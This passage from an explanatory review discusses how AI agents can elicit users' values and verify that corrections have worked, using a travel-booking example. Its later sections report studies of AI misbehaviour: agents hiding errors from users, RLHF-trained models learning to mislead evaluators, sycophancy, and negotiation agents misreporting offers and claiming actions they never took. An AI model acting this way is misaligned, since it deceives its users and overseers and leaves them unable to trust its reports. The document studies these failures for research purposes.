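All 388 participants then judged a set of new cases, and GPT-4 tried to predict their answers from what they had said or written earlier. Its predictions were better when participants had answered questions than when they had written a paragraph in 6 of 10 comparisons, or 7 of 10 when the measure also took speed of learning into account. The advantage on the bread cases wasn't statistically significant.

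Li and colleagues also asked participants how much the chatbot had raised aspects of their preferences that they hadn't considered. Ratings were higher for bread and email addresses than for articles, probably because those subjects have trickier borderline cases. This is some of the most direct evidence that an agent can raise something new to the user. But an aspect of a preference can be much smaller than a value. A user might consider for the first time whether an email address may contain a plus sign without learning anything about their values.

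One exchange about stealing bread comes closer to revealing an unanticipated value. The model described a person who steals from a large corporation to feed their family. The participant would probably accept that, but not stealing to get back at the corporation. The participant raised revenge, which wasn't in the question. The designers may not have thought of it either, although we can't tell from the transcript whether the participant had considered it before.

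Questions could also change people's views. Li and colleagues compared the judgements of people whom the model had questioned with those of people who had written a paragraph, and found no shift. This is only limited reassurance, because they compared the share of each group that said yes to each case, which could have stayed the same if the questions pushed some people towards yes and others towards no. The result also raises a doubt about whether the questions revealed anything new, since new considerations that mattered might have been expected to change some answers. Perhaps the test cases would have brought those considerations to mind anyway.

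### From choices to stated values

In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) start by asking what people paid attention to when they made choices. They define a value as a criterion for choosing that isn't merely instrumental. By this definition, wanting an intimate restaurant for a reunion with an old friend expresses a value, but needing the restaurant to be open doesn't.

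Their chatbot, also built on GPT-4, interviewed 500 people representative of the United States in age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant chose one of three questions a chatbot might receive and said what an AI should consider in its reply. The questions came from a Christian girl considering an abortion, a parent whose ten-year-old refused to do homework, and someone who wanted to know what weapons the rioters of 6 January used.

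If a participant answered with a slogan or a rule, the chatbot asked what good thing the rule was meant to protect. It could also ask about a time when the participant had lived by the value, or about a person they admired for it. It then wrote a "values card" with a title, a short summary and a list of things to pay attention to, which the participant could edit. The process produced a card for 97% of participants, even though some began with statements such as "Abortion is murder".

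An interview like this could reveal a value that the two train corrections never would. A user who says "I hate night trains" might, after a few questions, say they want to arrive with enough energy to enjoy the first evening with friends. That would also count against a flight at five in the morning, and might even favour a night train with a good bed.

The study also offers evidence about values that were new to a group. GPT-4 wrote stories in which a fictional person moved from one participant's value to another's, and participants judged whether that person had become wiser. If a majority agreed, the researchers linked the two values, which produced a network of 85 values and 100 links. They then ranked the values with PageRank, an algorithm that ranks a value higher if other highly ranked values lead to it.

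The researchers looked separately at 60 conversations with participants who said they had had or considered an abortion. The most common value among these participants was "Informed Autonomy", and it rose in the ranking as more people's judgements were added to the network. This suggests that people without relevant experience can come to favour a value held by those who have that experience. 70.3% of participants said they had learned something about other people's values.

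The evidence is weaker than it looks, because "Informed Autonomy" appeared in only about 13 (22%) of those 60 conversations. It also rose only under PageRank and fell slightly when the researchers counted direct votes. More importantly, participants judged stories that GPT-4 had written to make the change look like a gain in wisdom. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that a convincing story might sway people in either direction. A useful test would be to show other participants an equally well-written story in which the same person makes the opposite change.

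### Searching feedback for unstated preferences

Developers hold large collections of human choices between pairs of chatbot answers. Movva and colleagues searched seven of them for preferences that nobody had specified in advance:

1. Software turns each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracts one answer's list from the other's.
2. A sparse autoencoder, a neural network that describes each item with a few components from a larger set, learns 32 ways in which the answers in that collection tend to differ. About four of them apply to a typical pair.
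3. A language model looks at examples of each difference and describes it in words, such as "uses emojis".
4. A statistical model estimates how each difference affects people's choices when the length of the answers stays the same.

Like Freedman and Toni's formula for models' choices, the last step gives each feature a weight, which shows whether people tend to choose answers that have it. A reward model with no readable features predicted people's choices better than guessing did, and the features together achieved 67% of that improvement. One collection included people's explanations of their choices, which the method didn't use. A language model judged that 60.4% of 5,000 explanations matched at least one of the features that applied to the pair of answers. With four features that didn't apply, 33.3% still matched, so a good part of the agreement comes from features broad enough to match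 many explanations.

Some of the findings would have been easy to miss. In LMArena, a collection of users' votes on answers from anonymous chatbots, refusing a request lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points. Many of the refusals were correct, and users had voted for the unsafe alternative. Movva and colleagues did not find this preference when they applied an earlier method, *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis et al., 2025), which turns such collections into written principles.

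Researchers can also misinterpret a pattern that the search finds. In Community Alignment, an emphasis on sustainability lowered an answer's chance of winning by 34 points. The researchers read the examples and found that sustainability usually had nothing to do with the question, so people were apparently rejecting irrelevant answers. A dislike of concern for the environment seems a less likely explanation, because 75% of the participants placed themselves in the political centre or on the left.

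Mining feedback can therefore find preferences that were new to the designers. It doesn't show that these preferences are values, because nobody asks the people who made the choices whether they recognize the description. Movva and colleagues also note that the features correlate with choices but may not cause them.

### Criteria that change while people judge

People also discover requirements as they look at results. In the GATE study, one participant wrote that an email address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", then accepted one that ended in ".edu". Participants who wrote paragraphs about their taste in articles rated how well they had covered it at 5.3 out of 7, but lowered that rating to 3.9 after seeing the test articles. For paragraphs about stealing bread, the rating fell from 5.4 to 4.8.

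Shankar and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, studied this effect with nine people who build products on language models. The participants used a tool that helped them write criteria for a model's outputs and grade examples. They needed criteria to grade the outputs, but grading led them to add new criteria and reinterpret existing ones. The researchers call this "criteria drift" and argue that some criteria depend on the particular outputs people see, so nobody could write them all down before seeing any outputs.

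The study is small, and criteria for software outputs are narrower than values. But it supports the view that asking someone for a complete list of values before showing them anything will produce an incomplete list. Liscio and colleagues similarly argue that values can emerge during the process, and want agents to bring people together with others who rank values differently.

A travel-planning agent could show a user three very different trips before asking what matters to them. It should also expect the user's tenth correction to follow different standards from the first. The earlier corrections weren't necessarily mistakes, since the user may not yet have seen the option that made the new standards relevant.

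### Revealed or constructed

The main objection to all these methods is that they may create the values they are meant to find. Paul Slovic's *The Construction of Preference* (1995) reviews the psychological evidence for this and argues that people often work out their preferences when asked, and that how they are asked affects the result.

The best-known example involves two bets, one with a high chance of a modest prize and the other with a low chance of a large one. Many people choose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one. If they were only reporting a fixed preference, they should rank the bets the same way whether choosing or pricing. One explanation is that asking people for a price draws their attention to the size of the prize.

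A travel agent could run into the same problem. A user might choose a day train that costs 60 euros more than the night train, but say 30 when asked how much extra they would pay to avoid travelling at night. Neither answer is obviously the true one. An agent that asked only one of the questions would be confident in an estimate that depends partly on which question it asked.

An agent that proposes a value also influences the user's answer, because agreeing is easier than searching for a better description. Li and colleagues name automation bias as a risk of their own method. People also sometimes agree with little basis, as when participants in Yun and colleagues' study rated even answers based on random values as somewhat like their own. If a user says "Yes, that's me" when the agent suggests that they fear strangers, the agent should first consider how often users would agree with a wrong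 suggestion.

Comparing the agent's candidate value with decoys would show whether users recognize that value or would accept any plausible one. Suppose 70% of users recognize the candidate, while 50% recognize an equally plausible value that the agent picked at random. Only the 20-point difference is evidence for the candidate. With a single user, the agent could offer several candidates and a "none of these" option.

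An unprompted mention is better evidence, because the agent can't have suggested it. If the user wrote "I was exhausted for two days" before the agent said anything about sleep, the value came from the user. But the lack of an unprompted mention doesn't prove much. The researchers who kept misalignment diaries often struggled to name the values involved, so many real values would fail this check.

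Testing a value on new cases shows whether it applies beyond the conversation that produced it. A user who cares about sleep, for example, should also avoid a hotel above a nightclub, even when the agent hasn't mentioned sleep in that context. Klingefjord and colleagues tested a form of this transfer by mixing values from all three of their questions. Participants selected values from their own question 38.2% of the time and values from the other questions 38.3% of the time. The researchers take this as evidence that the cards generalize. However, they had preselected values similar to each participant's own, and a card that fits questions about both abortion and homework may be broad enough to fit almost any question.

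If a value stayed stable over time, that would help rule out a passing mood or a wish to please the chatbot. Sessions of five or fifteen minutes can't show whether people would give the same answer a month later. But a lasting value may still have started as the agent's suggestion, especially if the agent has kept booking quiet hotels and reminding the user why. To test stability fairly, the agent would have to stop mentioning the value for a while.

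People can also endorse a value on reflection. In the interview study, 89.1% of participants felt well represented, and those who had started from ideological statements felt no less well represented than the others. This is relevant to whether participants find the process acceptable, but it is weak evidence that they held the value beforehand, because people can sincerely endorse something they thought of ten minutes ago.

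Constructing a value can be good. Klingefjord and colleagues argue that people's values change for the better as they meet new situations and notice what they had overlooked. They call one value wiser than another in a given context if a person who learns to choose by it no longer needs the other. A user who used to insist on the cheapest train might come to care about how they feel on arrival, and might consider this an improvement. An agent that refused to follow the new value because the user hadn't held it before would be of little use.

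The harder case is when the agent could just as easily have led the user to a different value. Suppose the agent tells half of its users that their choice of trains shows concern for the climate, and tells the other half that it shows a love of slow travel. If both groups agree and are still choosing accordingly a year later, both values pass the checks for stability and endorsement, even though they reflect what the agent happened to say. A profile that separates what the user said from what the agent inferred should therefore also mark the values that the agent suggested and the user accepted, and these should be easier for a later correction to overturn.

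## Checking that a correction has worked

Suppose the travel agent next books a day train, and the user is pleased. The agent may have learned that this user needs sleep. It may instead have learned to avoid the company that ran the night train, and could book a night bus tomorrow. Or it may have learned nothing and booked the day train because it was the cheapest option this week. The user would be equally pleased in each case, so their approval doesn't show whether the correction worked.

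A user's satisfaction is evidence that the results they saw were good enough. To find out whether the agent's estimate of the user's values has improved, someone has to look at choices the user hasn't already corrected and compare the agent's reports with what it did.

### Test questions with known answers

Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021), in *Value Alignment Verification*, wanted something like a driving test for agents: a short set of questions that any agent can take and that only an aligned one should pass. They count an agent as aligned if, wherever it starts, the person loses at most a small amount ε by leaving the choices to it:

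value of the best possible course of action − value of the agent's course of action ≤ ε

The person's own reward function determines both values. If ε is 0, the agent has to choose perfectly.

The agent doesn't need the same weights as the person, since many different weights lead to the same choices. The test only has to show that the agent's weights are among them. If the person prefers trip A to trip B, the agent's weights must satisfy

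w₁ × (A₁ − B₁) + w₂ × (A₂ − B₂) + ... > 0

where A₁ and B₁ are the two trips' scores on the first feature, and so on. Any weights that break this inequality fail the question.

The thrifty traveller who can't sleep on trains has weights of 0.5 on cost saved, 0.1 on time saved and 0.4 on sleep. In the table below, c, t and s are the agent's weights on these features, and the numbers in brackets are each trip's scores in the same order.

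| The user prefers | To | So the agent's weights must satisfy |
|---|---|---|
| Day train (0.3, 0.7, 1) | Night train (0.8, 0.2, 0) | s > 0.5 × (c − t) |
| Slow daytime coach (0.8, 0.2, 1) | Fast, expensive option (0.3, 0.7, 1) | c > t |
| Nearly free night bus (1, 0.2, 0) | Very expensive day coach (0.1, 0.2, 1) | s < 0.9 × c |

Choosing the day train rules out agents that care too little about sleep, choosing the slow coach rules out agents that put time before money, and choosing the night bus rules out agents that would pay almost anything to avoid a night on the road. A question about a night train that saves less money would be redundant, because an agent that passes these three tests would also reject that train. Brown and colleagues remove such questions automatically, which keeps the tests short.

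In one example, a robot crossing a grid gains 50 points for reaching the goal, loses 1 for each ordinary square and loses 50 for each water square. The test needs only two questions, one to check that the robot would rather reach the goal than keep wandering, and the other to check that it would rather cross ordinary squares than water. Any robot that meets the method's assumptions and answers both correctly will behave perfectly on that grid, even if it assigns quite different point values.

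The three travel questions are less conclusive. If time hardly matters, they allow any weight on sleep between 0.5 and 0.9 times the weight on money. An agent near the bottom of that range would still put this user on some night trains they would rather avoid. Questions with intermediate savings would narrow the range.

Brown and colleagues also tried the method in a driving simulator. They built tests from a simulated person's preferences between pairs of drives, then checked whether the tests distinguished aligned agents from misaligned ones. One test used only six of the original 100 preferences and made no mistakes. In a pilot study with real people's preferences, accuracy was 72%.

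Even one human error can change the result of a short test. If each of six recorded preferences had a 10% chance of being wrong, all six would be right only 53% of the time, and a perfectly aligned agent would fail the test the other 47% of the time. Asking the person each question twice would catch some of these errors.

### Assumptions that real agents break

The guarantees assume that the agent acts rationally according to some reward function and that its answers reflect how it acts. Language models often give reasons that don't match what drives their choices, so it is safer to have the agent make real selections from test listings than to ask which trip it would pick.

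Watching an agent's actions cannot prove that a correction has worked. Brown and colleagues point out that an agent that acts correctly in a situation could act differently the next time it meets the same one. They compared several ways of choosing which situations to test. Concentrating on situations where a mistake would have serious consequences produced many redundant tests. A method that used very few tests passed more misaligned agents than one that used slightly more.

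The person and the agent also have to use the same features. If the agent has no feature for safety and no test question varies safety, the agent can pass and still book a dangerous route. Brown and colleagues suggest using robots that detect missing features and ask about them, like those that learn from feature traces. This helps only if the missing feature shows up in the feedback.

They also prove that two tests can verify alignment across infinitely many environments with the same reward function. However, the tester must be able to build any environment and see everything the robot would do in it, which nobody can do for an agent that answers email and books hotels.

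### New cases that separate a value from its signs

A correction can teach an agent the wrong lesson if the value it is meant to teach always appears together with a superficial feature. For example, someone may keep choosing doctors who take time to explain treatments, and those doctors may all happen to be family doctors. An assistant that learned "prefers family doctors" would correctly predict every past choice but steer this person away from a specialist who explains things well.

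Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Value Benchmark*, tested which lesson language models learn. Each trial had two parts:

1. The model read 5, 20 or 40 choices by one user. In every choice, a value and a surface feature went together. For example, the user always preferred an AI agent that avoids harm and writes formally to one that promotes justice and writes informally.
2. The model then predicted a choice in which the researchers had swapped the surface features. One option avoided harm but was informal, and the other promoted justice but was formal.

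A model would pick the harm-avoiding option if it had learned the value, or the formal one if it had learned the style. The score is the share of trials in which the model followed the value, so guessing would give 0.50. The benchmark covers 11 values and 20 surface features in settings such as healthcare, finance and education.

The nine models averaged 0.30 over about 105,000 trials. In follow-up experiments, the researchers asked the models to reason step by step, or told them explicitly to follow the underlying value.

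| Model | Examples only | Step-by-step reasoning | Told to follow the value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.38 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.30 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.27 |

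Forty examples worked no better than five, and larger models did slightly worse overall than smaller ones. Step-by-step reasoning lowered the average, apparently because it kept mentioning the surface features. Models followed tradition in 51% of trials but followed most other values much less often.

These scores are easy to over-interpret. The examples support both explanations equally well, so a model that follows the style hasn't made a logical error. People confirmed that the options expressed the intended values, with 98% accuracy in one check, but none of the human checks included the test itself, so it is unclear how far above 0.50 a sensible person would score. The newest model tested was GPT-4.1, from April 2025, so the scores may not describe current agents.

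A more useful finding is that the models accurately matched values to options when the researchers told them which values were involved, but had difficulty inferring the values from the choices. This is another reason for users to say why they are correcting an agent.

The design also works well for a single user. If the day trains the user chose were all run by the national railway, the tester can have the agent choose between a night train from that railway and a day train from a private company. An agent that picks the night train has probably learned to prefer the railway. More examples of day trains from the national railway would not reveal this.

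### The user's own judgement

Someone has to supply the right answers for test cases, and some failures are hard to test for. For example, a user may feel that an agent follows their instructions without understanding what they care about. Hegemann and colleagues built their questionnaire, the Perceived Value Alignment Scale, to measure such impressions consistently.

Researchers collected 1,429 statements from 79 existing questionnaires, reworded them, and removed duplicates and irrelevant ones, leaving 274. Seven experts then rated how relevant each statement was, which reduced the list to 106. About 600 people each watched or read one of six scenarios, such as a household robot at work or a chatbot planning a trip, and rated all 106 statements. The researchers looked for groups of statements that people answered in similar ways, and found two. After they tested the result on about 260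 new people, 13 statements remained.

Eight concern value understanding, such as whether the agent "knows why I prefer a certain action". Five concern value manifestation, such as whether it "led me away from what I wanted". People answer from 1 to 5, and the researchers reverse the scores for the five manifestation statements, which are all negative. The total gives both parts equal weight:

overall score = (average understanding score + average manifestation score) / 2

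Answers within each part were consistent (Cronbach's alpha of 0.89 and 0.91, where 1 is the maximum). The researchers also checked whether the scale could distinguish better from worse behaviour. One group saw a travel agent plan a budget trip to London, England. Another saw it plan a trip to London, Ontario, and ignore the budget. The manifestation scores differed by 0.96 standard deviations and the understanding scores by 0.45. Between a careful and a risky self-driving car, the manifestation scores differed by 0.81 and the understanding scores by 0.24.

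The scale can therefore detect obvious failures. But participants judged prepared scenarios, not agents they had used themselves, and all of them came from Britain or the United States. The split into two parts may also partly reflect the wording of the statements, because all the understanding statements are positive and all the manifestation statements are negative. There are no reference scores, so a score of 3.8 means little by itself, but a rise from 2.9 to 3.8 after a correction is more informative. A six-question version makes repeated measurement practical, though it was tested only on the data used to create it.

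Perceived alignment leaves out everything the user doesn't notice. Someone who never learns that the cheaper hotel was also the quieter one may give the agent the highest score. Hegemann and colleagues suggest testing the scale as a training signal, but they warn that a system trained to score higher on it may learn to appear understanding. They recommend combining the scale with measures of behaviour that don't depend on the user's impression.

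### Approving what one can't see

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) analyses what happens when people judge an agent's work without seeing all of it. In one example, an assistant installs software and can hide error messages from the user. If the user sees an error, they know the installation failed. If they see nothing, the assistant may have hidden a failure or not tried to install anything.

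Suppose a failed installation is worth −5 to the user and an untouched computer is worth 0. A user who sees no error might think there is an 80% chance that nothing happened:

apparent value of a hidden failure = 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × (−5) = −1

The failure looks 4 points better to the user when the assistant hides it. Training on this user's comparisons will therefore reward hiding errors, even though the user is judging sensibly from what they know. This would not happen with a user who always suspected the worst.

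Lang and colleagues call this "deceptive inflation", meaning that the agent appears to do better than it does. In a second failure, "overjustification", the agent gives up some real value to make a good impression, for example by filling the logs with unnecessary detail. Lang and colleagues prove that if the same events always look the same to the person, an agent that is optimal according to such feedback but not according to the person's true values must show at least one of these failures.

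Their remedy is to take the person's beliefs into account. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, develop this idea with an incident from earlier research. People watched a simulated robot hand on video and approved because they thought it had grasped a ball, but the hand was only in front of the ball. A system that knew what they believed could credit the approval to grasping:

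rating = sum of (how strongly the person believes each feature is present × how much they like it)

The system has the person's ratings and beliefs, so it can try to solve for how much they like each feature. This works if their beliefs vary enough. If the person believes that every successful grasp was also gentle, their ratings can't show whether they liked the success or the gentleness.

The evidence for this remedy is mostly theoretical. Lang and colleagues report small experiments in which modelling the person's view improved results, but also show that some ambiguity can remain however much feedback the system gets. Lang and Forré offer only a preliminary proposal for estimating real people's beliefs with large AI models. An agent that knows its user is mistaken can also do something simpler and tell them.

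People's beliefs about an agent's abilities also matter. A short road along a cliff is a good choice for an excellent driver but dangerous for a mediocre one. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which some participants first saw a video of a self-driving car driving well, others saw it crash, and a control group saw neither. Everyone then compared pairs of videos showing faster and more cautious driving, all of it legal.

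The researchers recruited 259 people and analysed data from 138 of them, 46 in each group, after attention checks and balancing. Participants who had seen the crash chose cautious driving more often than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015), though the effect was small. Neither group differed significantly from the control group. The analysis used only answers that participants were extremely confident about.

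In a simulated grid with a cliff, the researchers varied how often the agent moved at random and how often the simulated person giving feedback assumed it would. An agent with perfect control earned 7.92 points on average when the person assumed perfect control, but 3.47 when they assumed it would move at random half the time. An agent that did move at random half the time earned −7.36 when the person assumed this, and −8.45 when they assumed perfect control. But when the agent moved at random 10% of the time, assuming perfect control gave the best result, even though the assumption was inaccurate.

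Dandekar and colleagues recommend telling people about an agent's known limits and showing them its current behaviour from time to time. The experiment shows that a video can shift people's preferences, but didn't test whether these measures produce better agents. A traveller who thinks the agent can't rebook a missed connection may ask for long layovers, and the agent could mistake this for a preference for unhurried travel. A sentence telling the traveller that the agent can rebook would prevent this.

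### Training on approval

Mistaken approval does more harm when developers train on it, because training reinforces whatever earned the approval. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compares language models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback. In one task, the model read a long passage, picked one of two answers to a question and argued for it. In another, it wrote a program. Evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer and ten minutes to judge a program, and were paid more when they judged correctly.

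The researchers trained the question-answering model in two ways, using judgements of similar answers or general votes on chatbot replies. For programming, they imitated human checking by rewarding programs that passed the two easiest tests.

| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of similar answers | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
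| Questions, general chatbot votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | Up 18.3 points |

The models got hardly any better at the tasks. When answering questions, they learned to select or invent supporting evidence. The programs they wrote became harder to read and more likely to pass the evaluators' simple tests while being wrong. After one kind of training, people's judgements of the answers were less accurate than a coin toss.

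Wen and colleagues tried to detect the misleading outputs by examining the models' internal activity. The same technique had been nearly perfect at detecting a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but here it did no better than chance. So a detector that works on deliberately trained deception may miss deception that training produces by accident. The models were small and are now old. People with more time would have caught more errors, but users who delegate work to an agent often spend less than three minutes checking it.

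People can also approve of an agent because it flatters them. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, within days of releasing it because the updated model was excessively agreeable. The company later explained that it had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training reward, which had weakened other signals that limited flattery. The update had done well in OpenAI's standard tests, and the users who tried it before release had seemed to like it. OpenAI restored the earlier version and added tests for flattery to its release process.

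Researchers call this tendency sycophancy. A 2026 study by Jain and colleagues found that models often agree with users more when they can see earlier interactions with them, so agents that remember their users are at particular risk. If a user asks "You do understand now that I need my sleep, don't you?", a yes is very little evidence that the correction worked. A better test is to start a fresh session, request a trip without mentioning sleep, and see what the agent books.

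### Reports that don't match the record

An agent can also get a good result and give a false account of how it did so. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (Pan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reports 11,200 negotiations between agents over prices, contracts and shared goods, using eight models. In half of them, one agent could consult a simulated user, who had to approve the final deal. In the other half, both agents had only written instructions.

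Agents with a user won 13.7% more on average. But in 14.3% of these negotiations they misled or pressured their own user at least once. The most common problem was misreporting, at 13.0%, such as telling the user that the other side had offered $52 when it had offered $48, or leaving out an important alternative. In 3.3% of negotiations the agent claimed an action it hadn't taken, and in 2.5% it invented a reason to hurry.

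Claude Haiku 4.5 misreported to its user in 46.0% of negotiations, while GPT-5.6 Terra did so in 1.3%. Agents misled or pressured the user in 8.6% of cases even when the user replied only with neutral messages such as "I'll leave it to you". One agent told its user that it would make a counteroffer, accepted the other side's proposal instead, and then blamed "the system".

Agents also misrepresented their users' priorities to the other side. They presented a flexible preference as a fixed limit in 17.35% of negotiations with a user, compared with 2.92% without one. One user described a price as "a strong target, not a hard minimum", and the agent told the other side that it was non-negotiable. In such cases, the agent has the correct information about what the user wants but passes on something else.

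None of these behaviours was associated with better or worse deals, so a good price says nothing about whether the agent's account was honest. This is a strong argument against judging a correction by its results alone. It also means that a test with only written instructions can miss behaviour that appears once the agent is talking to someone. (An agent without a user can't mislead one, so for those behaviours the comparison shows only that they occur.)

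Pan and colleagues simulated the users, used another language model to identify the misbehaviour, and didn't test a remedy. They found the false reports by comparing what agents told their users with the messages the agents had exchanged with the other side, so an obvious remedy is to let users see the record. For example, a travel-booking agent could attach the original search results and receipts to its summary, and a separate program could check for contradictions.

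### False feedback

People can also mislead the agent. Some do it for fun, like many visitors to the career-counselling chatbot. Others hide the real reason for a choice because they are ashamed of it, or exaggerate to try to get a better deal. The harm from a false answer depends partly on how reliable the agent assumes its user to be. An agent that assumes a high rationality coefficient will sharply change its estimate of the user's values after a single choice, even if the choice was a joke.

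A member of a group can benefit from exaggerating. Suppose five friends rate the importance of sleep from 0 to 10, and their honest ratings are 2, 3, 4, 5 and 7. The friend who wants a 7 says 10 instead.

| How the agent combines the ratings | Honest ratings | After the exaggeration |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 4.2 | 4.8 |
| Midpoint between the lowest and highest (egalitarian) | 4.5 | 6 |
| Median | 4 | 4 |

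Under the egalitarian rule, this friend gets most of what they want by lying. The lie doesn't move the median, and the friend could change it only by giving a rating below 4, which would move it away from what they want. But an honest 10 from someone with a serious sleep disorder also leaves the median unchanged, so an agent that uses the median needs another way to protect such people, such as a limit on how bad a trip may be for any one traveller.

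If corrections affect many users, developers can require agreement from several independent people, limit how much any one account can change, and record where each correction came from so they can undo it. These precautions work less well for personal values, because nobody else can contradict what someone says about, for example, their own sleep. An agent can compare the statement with the user's later choices, especially ones that require the user to give something up. But a mismatch doesn't prove that the user lied, since people also misjudge themselves.

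### When to stop checking

Every check takes the user's time, so at some point another one isn't worth it. In Brown and colleagues' driving simulation, accuracy barely improved after the first 50 preferences. That number applies to a simulated person and a simple task, but returns probably diminish in other settings too.

The more tests an agent passes without a failure, the lower its failure rate is likely to be. If an agent fails in a share p of cases, the probability that it passes n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. An agent with a failure rate of 14% would therefore pass 20 tests in a row about 5% of the time, so a rate that high is still plausible after 20 successes. By the same standard, the highest plausible failure rate is about 5% after 60 successes and about 1% after 300. These estimates apply to the agent's future work only if the tests resemble it. Cases designed to expose a particular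 error can find it much faster, but they can't be used to estimate how often the agent will fail in ordinary use.

Whether 14% is acceptable depends on how much a mistake costs. If a wrong non-refundable ticket costs 150 euros, a 14% risk means an expected loss of 21 euros, so asking the user one more question is clearly worthwhile. If the agent is ordering a 4-euro coffee, the expected loss is 56 cents, and the user would probably rather not be bothered.

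The agent can also skip a question if the answer wouldn't change what it does. If time hardly matters, the user's weight on sleep after the three test questions could be anywhere from 0.5 to 0.9 times the weight on money. Suppose a night train beats a day train by 0.4 on cost saved. The day train is better for every weight in that range, so the agent can book it without asking. If the night train is ahead by 0.7, the better choice depends on where in the range the weight falls, and the agent should ask.

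A decision to stop checking shouldn't be permanent. An old result may no longer apply after a new model version, an edited memory or a change in the user's life, or when the agent makes a new kind of purchase.

### An acceptance checklist

No study has tested this list as a whole. It is meant for corrections that will affect many later decisions, and a correction about a small matter of taste needs much less checking.

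- The user wrote down their answers to a few test choices before seeing the agent's, and the agent's choices match.
- The agent follows the value when the usual surface sign points the other way, as with a day train from an unfamiliar company.
- It also knows where the value stops. It still offers the night bus when the saving is large enough for this user.
- It does all this in a fresh session, through real selections, without a reminder of the correction.
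- Things that worked before the correction still work.
- The agent's summary agrees with the receipts, messages and search results.
- The user has seen the options the agent rejected and still thinks the result reflects what matters to them.
- Someone has decided which mistakes would be too costly to risk, and the agent asks before taking a step that could cause one.
- The user knows how to reopen the matter, and a new model version or a change in circumstances triggers another check.
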